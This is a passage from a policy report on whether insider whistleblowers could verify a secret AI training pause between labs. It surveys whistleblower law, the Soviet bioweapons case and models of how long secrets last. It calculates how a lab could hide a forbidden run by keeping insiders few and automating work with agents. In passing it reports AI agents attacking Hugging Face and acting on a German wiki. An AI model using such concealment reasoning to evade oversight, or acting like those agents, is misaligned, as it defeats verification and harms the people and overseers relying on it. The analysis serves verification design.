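The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more dangers than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also override confidentiality agreements and clauses that force employees into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of becoming law, but in late August it was still only a proposal. The engineer could use such a law even if the pause was private, as long as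 she reasonably believed that the run posed a danger of this kind. She would still have to report the danger internally or to the government. Bullock and Arnold say the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms, or any disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

European law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 this has explicitly included breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report to the European Commission's AI Office through a secure online tool launched in November 2025. Under the directive, someone who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action, usually within three months, can go to the press and keep their protection. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. The directive also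 covers relatives who might suffer retaliation, and LawAI thinks this matters in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. But breaking a private pause wouldn't necessarily violate the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could probably report to the AI Office, but she couldn't count on European law to protect her from being fired.

US securities law became more important to AI whistleblowers when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, and employees can't waive this protection. Google's and Meta's staff already had it. If a listed lab told investors it was keeping to a pause while secretly training a new model, any employee could reasonably report this as fraud and might earn a reward. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded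 more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold, which suggests that money can persuade people to speak when conscience alone doesn't. But the employee would need to point to a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, so a lab that had never mentioned the pause to them would be much harder to accuse.

### What the labs' own policies reveal

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it in late 2025 as too general, with few specific guarantees for employees. Reports also went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. SB 53 requires the internal channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word, so it isn't clear whether a lab can still send reports through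 its legal team.

Anthropic was then about to publish its whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, welcomed that no scandal had forced it to. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. One AI company, which Koch wouldn't name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for more openness about these policies.

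These policies describe how a company is supposed to handle a complaint, but outsiders can't learn from them whether anyone has made one. AIWI wants labs to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not committed to this by late 2025, and it wasn't clear whether Anthropic would. SB 53 doesn't require it either, since the monthly updates it requires go only to the person who complained and the quarterly ones to the company's leaders.

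The total number of complaints wouldn't help a rival much, because most complaints at a large company have nothing to do with AI safety. During a pause, a lab could instead publish how many employees had reported a forbidden run. A count of zero would be only mildly reassuring, since employees may not trust the reporting channel. But publishing a false zero could break the law, and any employee who had reported a run would then have a clear violation to take to the attorney general.

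Internal channels can also delay exposure. A journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all had tried an official channel before they approached the press or legislators. If the engineer waits two months to see whether her managers will act, the forbidden run continues in the meantime.

### Who hears about a report

Even a legally protected report may never reach a rival lab. SB 53 allows the attorney general to pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention other companies. Before sharing a report, the attorney general has to consider the lab's trade secrets and cybersecurity. A rival might learn from the annual summary that several people had reported something, but not which lab they worked for. The European and securities authorities generally keep reports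 confidential while they investigate.

The rival would probably find out if the attorney general sued, because court filings are usually public. In the Hugging Face case, the state issued a subpoena about eleven weeks after the attack became public and sued about six weeks later. An investigation that began with one engineer's claim about a hidden training run could easily take longer. The lab might also settle quietly, stop the run and keep whatever it had gained.

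Labs negotiating a pause could deal with part of this problem by agreeing in advance that if an authority confirms a forbidden run, it may immediately tell the other signatories. The engineer could then warn the rival lab through a legally protected report to that authority. California might have to amend SB 53 first, because the statute doesn't clearly allow the attorney general to share such a report with a private company.

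## A treaty without inspectors: the Soviet biological weapons programme

In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, so other governments relied on intelligence services, defectors and accidents to detect violations. They suspected a breach within five years, but it took more than 14 to get evidence their leaders would act on.

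### What the treaty left out

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

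Under the treaty text reproduced by the National Academies, countries promise to consult one another about problems. A country that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Half a century later, UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) still described verification as an "elusive" part of the system.

The convention also permits defensive work, such as making vaccines. Scientists often have to grow a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine against it, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The Soviet Union could therefore claim that almost anything an outsider might discover was defensive.

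### How Biopreparat stayed secret

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its existing weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that hid weapons work behind drug-making and biotechnology. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that the network employed at least 50,000 people at its height, at 52 sites, and that military sites employed another 15,000. Some of the Biopreparat sites were only workshops or garages, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them.

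Far fewer than 65,000 people knew about the breach. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians didn't know the ultimate purpose of their work, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). Every secret activity had a cover story, known as a "legend". If an outsider learned of work on a dangerous virus, the legend might be that the institute was developing a vaccine. A local official who got curious about a Biopreparat institute would be told that its research was defensive and therefore secret. So even someone who saw through the civilian story would be given another, in which the secret work was legal.

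The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it broke a treaty, and people needed a special "F clearance" to know about it. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers knew little about high-level decisions. They picked up some information from military scientists while working or relaxing together. Similar gossip at an AI lab could reach a rival within days, but the Soviet managers who heard it worked for the same secret programme and could rarely leave the country.

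Staff who did know the programme's purpose had a reason to think it was justified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended briefings where the KGB accused the United States of running an offensive programme too. Some found the briefings crude, but anyone who believed them would have felt less need to expose their own country's programme.

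The United States abandoned its programme in 1969, but the FBI and the US Army then used a double agent until 1971 to tell the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this deception didn't influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty. It was still reckless, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating has less reason to keep its own promise.

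### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and killed more than 60 people. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents.

The news took six months to reach the West. In October 1979 a Frankfurt-based Russian-language newspaper with links to Soviet émigrés published a brief report of a germ accident that it said had killed thousands. The CIA thought the evidence was too weak to blame the accident on an illegal weapons store. After more detailed reports early in 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. They already had this data,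 but learned from the émigrés' rumours where to look in it. By March 1980 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents".

Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax was common among livestock in the region and had killed animals that spring. The city was closed to foreigners, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

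The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. Much of it was second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government also accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that investigators, including Meselson, later found unsubstantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

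Meselson was wrong about Sverdlovsk, but his doubts were reasonable. The first reports had exaggerated the number of deaths and described an explosion that probably never happened. Rival AI labs could face the same difficulty with a leak that is right about a forbidden training run but wrong about its size or location, and the accused lab could truthfully deny those details.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson could investigate in the city itself. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out the probable daytime locations of 66 patients during the week of the accident. Sixty were in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. The wind had blown along that line on 2 April, and livestock had died in villages farther along it. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies for more than a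 decade. These were some of the best evidence, but outsiders couldn't use them until the pathologists were able to publish and talk freely.

Even this did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores might have escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. Investigators needed evidence from people who had done the work to show that it was offensive.

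### Pasechnik's defection and the time to exposure

By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had gathered a lot of intelligence suggesting an illegal programme, but their leaders did little about it. Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only nuclear weapons really mattered. He writes that after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks and let their biological weapons experts retire or move to other work.

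In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. He could describe the programme's scale and aims from the inside. According to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), his defection finally got the attention of senior American and British policymakers.

The time to exposure depends on what counts as exposure. Counting from the day the treaty took effect gives these figures:

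| Date | What outsiders learned | Time since March 1975 | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Émigré reports of a germ accident | About 4½ years | Looked for more evidence |
| March 1980 | The DIA's conclusion that an illegal store was likely | 5 years | Asked the Soviet Union for an explanation and later accused it publicly, without result |
| October 1989 | Pasechnik's first-hand account | About 14½ years | Protested privately, then obtained visits |
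| April 1992 | Russia's public admission | 17 years | Negotiated an agreement on further visits |

The best single estimate is the 14½ years until Pasechnik's defection, because that was when the United States and Britain got evidence their leaders would act on. Counting from when the Soviet Union signed the convention would add three years.

Even then the two governments moved slowly. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta about five weeks after the defection but did not raise the subject, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, more than six months after Pasechnik reached Britain. Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about the programme as many as 15 times over the next 14 months, Leitenberg says, and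 Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

Western leaders had reason to be cautious, because they were negotiating the future of Germany with Gorbachev, whose power was weakening. An AI lab that learned of a rival's breach might also stay quiet for a while, perhaps because it was negotiating a business deal with the rival or feared that the news would bring stricter regulation for everyone.

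Past lies also made it harder for Soviet officials to confess. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and telling it that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the ministry backed down. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still using talking points that included the line "We have no biological weapons", according to a memo Hoffman obtained.

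### What the defectors made possible

In January 1991, an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes, which the two governments had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. The hosts had used the long negotiations before the visit to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors left more suspicious than before, and they could recognise much of the deception because an insider had told them what to expect.

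The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush privately that the American accusations were true, and in April he acknowledged publicly that the programme had violated the convention.

Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States that year. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, which gave him a much wider view of the organisation than Pasechnik had had. Davis writes that after Alibek's defection, the United States and Britain were certain enough of ongoing offensive work to challenge the new Russian government openly. Insiders were still useful after the official confession because outsiders needed to know whether Yeltsin had kept his promise to end the programme.

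In September 1992 the three countries signed an agreement that allowed visits to non-military sites, normally at 24 hours' notice. Visitors to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 found aerosol test chambers, large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. Russian teams also visited sites in the United States and Britain. According to Kelly, the drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. AI labs asked to admit visitors chosen by a competitor would probably be at least as reluctant.

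The visits never included the military laboratories. Talks about access collapsed in 1996, and three major laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that the people who had spoken openly came from Biopreparat, and that nobody from the Ministry of Defence had described the ministry's programme truthfully. Nobody outside Russia knows for certain when the programme ended or whether it ended completely.

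Experts also disagree about what the programme achieved. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had plague warheads ready for intercontinental missiles before 1985, but Leitenberg says he found no evidence of such weapons. Russian officials have since retracted Yeltsin's admission and say that all the work was defensive. Two senior defectors established that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but their accounts did not reveal everything it had done.

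### How AI labs differ

Speaking out was far more dangerous for a Soviet scientist than it is for an AI researcher. Pasechnik needed permission to travel abroad, and then had to defect. Rotblat's societal verification, under which citizens would report violations, was unlikely to work in a police state. Under Russian law, people can still go to prison for revealing secrets from before 1992. An AI researcher might lose money or face a lawsuit, but she can usually join a competitor in the same city. Using the Soviet case to estimate how often insiders at an AI lab would talk would therefore give a figure that is much too low.

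AI researchers can also check what their managers say about rivals. If a manager at OpenAI said that Anthropic had already broken a pause, an engineer might well know someone at Anthropic to ask. A Soviet scientist who doubted the KGB's claims about American weapons couldn't call an American scientist to check.

But an AI project could need far fewer people. The Soviet programme required test sites, specialised factories and thousands of workers, while a lab might carry out a forbidden training run with dozens of staff and a data centre it already owned. The lab could also benefit from the breach much sooner. Even if insiders exposed it ten times as fast as the Soviet programme was exposed, that would take nearly a year and a half, and by then the lab could have trained and released a new model.

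If a pause allowed some kinds of training, a lab's managers could tell engineers that a forbidden run was safety research, just as Biopreparat's staff said that weapons work was vaccine research. An agreement that banned every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, would remove this cover story. An engineer could then recognise a violation from the size of the run alone, which is much easier to find out than what her managers intend to do with the model.

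An accident is also less likely to expose a hidden training run than a hidden weapons programme. The anthrax killed people downwind, and American analysts could check the rumours against satellite images and intercepted messages. A model in training usually harms nobody outside the building. Rival labs can buy satellite images of a data centre, but these wouldn't show whether its chips were training a forbidden model or running existing models for customers.

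## How long a secret breach would last

To learn anything from the absence of leaks, a rival lab needs some idea of how long a breach would normally stay secret. In the cases so far, secrets lasted from eight days to 14½ years.

| Case | Number who knew | Time to exposure | Channel | Precision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% compute pledge | Unknown; the team had about 25 people | 6 to 10½ months | A resignation, then anonymous staff | Well under 20%, but no figure | Researchers left; no known penalty |
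| Missing approval for the GPT-4 test in India | Unknown | 18 to 19 months | A named former employee | One clear claim, second-hand and denied | Contributed to Altman's brief dismissal, before the public knew |
| GPT-4o's hurried safety tests | Unknown | About 2 months | Anonymous staff | Exact, and OpenAI confirmed it | A promise of more time for tests |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Possibly more than 500 | About 7 years | A former employee who refused to sign, then documents | Exact | OpenAI withdrew most of the terms |
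| Astra's design | Unknown; probably many engineers | Unknown; at least several weeks | An anonymous insider | Named the technique | Protests, but no delay to the launch |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Unknown | 8 days for the attack; up to 16 for OpenAI's role | The victim, then OpenAI | Detailed | Investigations and a lawsuit |
| Agents on the German wiki | Unknown; possibly a few dozen | About 16 weeks | Outside researchers | Detailed | OpenAI reviewed and disclosed more |
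| Medicare portal | Unknown | 14 weeks | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public | One dated incident | A public rebuke |
| Soviet biological weapons | Unknown; far fewer than 65,000 | 14½ years | A defector | Detailed and first-hand | Private protests, then visits |

The number of people who knew is a guess or a blank in almost every row. This is a serious gap, because the usual argument that a breach couldn't stay secret is that too many people would know. Researchers have tried to work out how the number of insiders affects how long a secret lasts, and their methods can give at least a rough idea of how long a lab could hide a breach.

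### Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. In his model, N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance L that it has come out within t years is:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, the same calculation that Conjecture used for its group of 30. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one person talks in that year. Grimes uses that chance as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts the rate into a chance of exposure within t years.

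To estimate p, he took three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that by the time each one came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%, and then worked backwards:

| Secret | Who exposed it | N | Years hidden | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Edward Snowden, 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
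| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | Peter Buxtun, 1972 | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | Frederic Whitehurst, 1998 | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in ten thousand |

The highest value is 60 times the lowest. Grimes used the lowest, which most favors secrecy, and still found that a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 staff would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

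The same figures suggest that an AI lab could keep a breach secret much more easily. At the lowest estimate of each person's yearly chance of exposing a secret, about 2,500 people could keep one for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. A lab that wants to break a pause might need a few hundred people to keep the secret for six months.

### Problems with Grimes's estimates

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so Grimes's values of p may be too high. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to make up for it.

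One of those assumptions was the number of insiders. Grimes counted the entire NSA staff as knowing about PRISM, though he thought the real number was probably much lower. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service, although the study mainly concerned its small venereal disease division. If fewer people knew, each must have been more likely to talk. The FBI scandal involved 28 hair analysts, at least 26 of whom gave misleading testimony. Using 28 in the formula instead of Grimes's 500 raises p from about 0.00025 to 0.0044.

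The choice of cases makes the estimate of p too high, the inflated headcounts make it too low, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, revealed more. Little changed until Snowden produced documents in 2013. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals without exposing it. A rival lab could likewise hear a true rumour about a forbidden training run years before anyone proves it. Grimes's model therefore estimates the time until somebody talks, which may be much shorter than the time until rivals believe them.

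Insiders also influence one another, as the cluster of accusations against OpenAI in mid-2024 suggests. Suppose 3,000 insiders each have a 0.15% chance per year of exposing a secret. If they act independently, the chance that it comes out within six months is 89%. Now suppose the lab is equally likely to be one where staff feel free to talk and each has a 0.3% chance, or one where everyone is too frightened to say anything. The average chance per person is still 0.15%, but the chance of exposure within six months drops to 49%, and adding more frightened people wouldn't raise it.

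Grimes's formula also has a mistake. It uses the probability that at least one person talks as a yearly rate of exposure, and since a probability can't exceed 100%, the rate can't exceed one exposure a year. At that rate, the chance of exposure within a year is 63%, so even a secret known to all eight billion people on Earth would, under the formula, have a 37% chance of lasting the year. The chance of exposure within six weeks can't exceed 11%, which makes the formula useless for judging whether a large lab could hide something briefly.

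Grimes published a correction, but it was for a different mistake. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016), in a comment on the journal's website titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that some of the paper's curves fell when they couldn't. When Grimes let the number of insiders shrink as they died, the chance that the secret had ever come out rose for some years and then fell, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equation by adding up the risk over time. For a one-off event with insiders aged 40 on average, he had put the limit for keeping the chance of exposure below 5% at about 650 people. The corrected limit is 1,328 people over ten years. The results for a constant number of insiders didn't change, and neither did the 63% ceiling.

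### A simpler rate, and the 2023 OpenAI hack

The ceiling disappears if the rate of exposure is p times N, because doubling the number of insiders then doubles the rate. The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−pNt), and the expected time to exposure is 1/(pN) years. For small groups, this gives almost the same answers as Grimes's formula.

Finding a p that suits an AI lab is harder. One OpenAI secret is unusually helpful because we know when the company told its staff. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from an employee forum, but not from the systems where it built its models. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024) summarises the New York Times report on the hack. Executives told employees in April 2023 but not the public, and they didn't notify law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no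 ties to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner responded with his memo to the board about weak security. He later alluded to the hack on a podcast, shortly before the Times made it public in July 2024.

The secret therefore lasted about 15 months. Sam Altman had put the number of employees at 375 in January 2023, according to the Observer. Grimes assumes even odds of exposure by the time a secret comes out. On that assumption, each insider's chance of exposing the secret in a given year is p = 0.693 / (375 × 1.25), or about 1 in 700, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and 1.25 is the number of years. This is six times Grimes's highest estimate, but his insiders worked for governments, and he counted many people who probably knew nothing.

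| Insiders | Expected time to exposure | Chance within six weeks | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 13 years | 1% | 4% |
| 500 | 16 months | 8% | 31% |
| 3,000 | Under 3 months | 40% | 89% |

A closed project at a lab that has followed Aschenbrenner's advice on compartmentalisation would involve roughly 50 people. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names about 500 contributors. A secret would reach 3,000 people only if a large lab made no effort to restrict it.

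The table also indicates how much the absence of leaks should reassure a rival. A rival that initially puts the chance of a breach at 20% would lower its estimate to about 3% after six months without a leak if 3,000 people would have known about the breach. The estimate would fall to 15% with 500 insiders and only to 19% with 50. So if a lab can limit knowledge of a forbidden training run to a few dozen people, six months without a leak is almost no evidence that it is keeping its promise.

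### How far to trust the estimate

All of this rests on one secret that happened to come out. Even if the model is right, a single case is compatible with very different values of p, because the hack might have stayed secret for an unusually long or short time. Excluding the most extreme 5% at each end, p could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.006. The expected time to exposure for 500 insiders would then be between four months and 18 years.

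The headcount is uncertain too. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) put OpenAI's staff at around 300 in January 2023, and *ChatGPT's One-Year Anniversary* (2023) put it at about 770 by November. By mid-2024, LinkedIn listed more than 2,000. If every new hire heard about the hack, p falls to about 0.0006, but p rises if executives told only some of the staff.

Similar sums for two of the earlier cases give very different values of p. If OpenAI's exit agreements gained signatories steadily from 2017 until about 500 people had signed, p comes out at roughly 0.0004, since the terms stayed secret for about seven years. In the case of the compute pledge, about 25 people on the Superalignment team were in a position to know that they weren't getting their chips, and the news came out after ten and a half months, so p was about 0.03. Some managers knew as well, which would lower that figure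 a little.

This 80-fold gap makes some sense. People who had signed an exit agreement stood to lose a lot of money and weren't hiding a danger to the public. The Superalignment researchers thought that OpenAI was neglecting something vital, and their leader had just resigned. Staff on a forbidden training run might feel as strongly, but a careful lab would choose people who didn't. For a group of 50, the expected time before a leak is 50 years with the lower value of p and eight months with the higher one.

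The hack probably falls between these cases because it was embarrassing and raised real worries about security, but few employees would have thought the public urgently needed to know. So 0.0015 is a reasonable middle guess, but no one should rely on it when deciding whether to sign an agreement.

The German wiki incident is consistent with this estimate. If a few dozen people at OpenAI knew about it for at most six and a half weeks, the estimate implies around a 1% chance that one of them would expose it in that time. Nobody did, but almost any other low estimate would also fit that outcome.

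### What research on corporate fraud adds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the SEC (7%) or the companies' auditors (10%). Journalists, industry regulators and others revealed the rest. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of any money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% elsewhere.

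In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated how much fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them would normally have gone unnoticed. The economists compared them with other companies and concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

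Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose only about 6% of all corporate frauds (17% of one third). This estimate is very rough because the studies cover different periods and define fraud differently, but it is far lower than we would expect if an employee always spoke up.

A third is also well below the even odds used in the estimate from the hack. If only a third of secrets like the hack would have come out within 15 months, p falls to about 0.0009, and the expected time to exposure with 500 insiders rises from 16 months to 28.

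There are reasons to expect AI labs to leak more than this. A typical accounting fraud involves a few people in finance who benefit from it, while a large training run involves engineers in several teams, some of whom already worry about catastrophe. On the other hand, a listed company has outside auditors and investors who check its accounts for problems. If two labs agree to a pause without formal verification, nobody does the equivalent job, so insiders have to do a larger share of the detection.

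### When a breach pays

Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who points out that many conspiracies need to stay hidden only until they achieve their aim. A lab considering a breach would weigh what it gains while the breach is hidden against what it loses when the breach comes out.

Let g be the gain per month, T the expected number of months before exposure, and C the loss on exposure. The breach pays if:

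g × T > C

With the simple rate, T is 12/(pN) months. A breach is therefore worthwhile for the lab if N is smaller than 12g/(pC), so a lab can make a breach worthwhile by keeping the number of insiders low enough. If the loss from exposure equals the gain from a year of extra training, and p is 0.0015, the breach is worthwhile if fewer than about 670 people know. If the loss equals only three months' gain, the limit rises to nearly 2,700 people. To deter a breach known to 50 people, the loss has to exceed 13 years of gains.

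If the rate of exposure is constant, a lab does no better by limiting a breach of the pause to a few weeks. A shorter breach carries less risk of exposure but also benefits the lab less, and the expected gain and expected loss shrink by the same proportion. So a breach that is worthwhile over six months is also worthwhile over six weeks, on a smaller scale.

The gains from a real training run vary from month to month. A model is of little use until it is nearly finished, so a leak in the second month of a six-month run would deprive the lab of much more of the benefit than a leak in the fifth. This helps deterrence if rivals find out early. But once the model exists, the lab can use it to speed up its next project, and each further month of secrecy may benefit the lab more than the one before.

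The lab could still be exposed after the run ends, because people can talk about it for years afterwards, as Kokotajlo did about the test in India. Late exposure might still bring lawsuits or drive away researchers, but it would do less to help a rival that had kept to the pause and fallen behind.

Judging by the last column of the case table, C has usually been small. OpenAI lost some researchers and changed some policies but kept growing. Exposure has become more damaging since the agents' attacks, but a lab that expected to gain a decisive lead might still accept several investigations.

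Signatories can raise all three quantities in the inequality. They can raise C by agreeing on penalties in advance. They can raise p by promising not to sue people who report a breach, or by paying them, as the health-care figures suggest. They can raise N by requiring each lab to tell its whole staff which large runs are under way. If a lab tells 3,000 people about its runs instead of 50, the expected time to exposure falls from 13 years to under three months, provided it discloses every large run.

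### Agents reduce the number of insiders

Labs may soon need far fewer people to carry out a secret training run. OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

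Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The checks, which the agents did best, matter a great deal for informal verification because someone who watches a training run is well placed to notice that it shouldn't be happening. If agents do most of the watching, the engineers who used to do it may never find out that the run exists.

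Researchers also have less reason to ask one another for help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek technical support. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This presumably helps productivity, but researchers learn something about a colleague's run when they help fix it, and at OpenAI they now do this less often.

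OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent workdays per day in October, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. If an agent's workday were as useful as a person's, 50 researchers with agents could do the work of 335 people. With p at 0.0015, a secret known to 335 people would last an expected two years, compared with 13 years for a secret known to 50.

This overstates the present effect, because running time measures activity rather than useful work. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' poor judgment and "AI slop". The company's survey of 101 people provides a more cautious figure. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Cutting a group of 500 insiders by 40% would lengthen the expected life of their secret from 16 months to 27.

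Other labs are moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much AI research is done by AI. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

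For now, people at OpenAI set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system, so even a heavily automated project has some human insiders. But they would mostly be managers and senior researchers, who have the most to gain from a successful breach and the most to explain if it comes out. Automation could therefore reduce both the number of insiders (N) and the chance that each one talks (p). If a lab needed only 20 people, each half as likely to talk as the staff who knew about the hack, the expected time to exposure would be 67 years.

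OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. AI agents can expose a project in ways that careful employees wouldn't, as the agents on the German wiki showed, so a lab hiding a forbidden run would have good reason to cut its agents off from the internet.

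## Whether insiders can replace inspection

When a lab's staff say nothing for months, a rival can't tell whether the lab is keeping its promise or successfully hiding a breach. An inspector doesn't have to wait for someone to talk. Nearly two years passed before a witness supported Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had skipped a safety review in India. An inspector entitled to see the safety board's minutes and the record of which model the chatbot ran on could probably have settled the matter in a day.

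An inspector can also work to a schedule. If OpenAI had agreed to show an auditor every quarter how much compute its Superalignment team was getting, outsiders could have learned about the shortage without anyone resigning. The agreement could also have named someone to rule on disputes. Nobody had the authority to decide which reading of the 20% pledge was correct, so people can still argue about whether OpenAI broke it.

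Inspection would also help honest labs. An honest lab can deny an anonymous source's accusation, but so can a lab that is cheating. If an inspector finds no breach, that is evidence in the lab's favour, provided the inspector would probably have found one if it existed.

| | Informal verification | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | Rivals wait for an insider to talk | An inspector asks, and the lab has agreed to answer |
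| Timing | Whenever an insider decides to speak | Agreed dates, or short notice |
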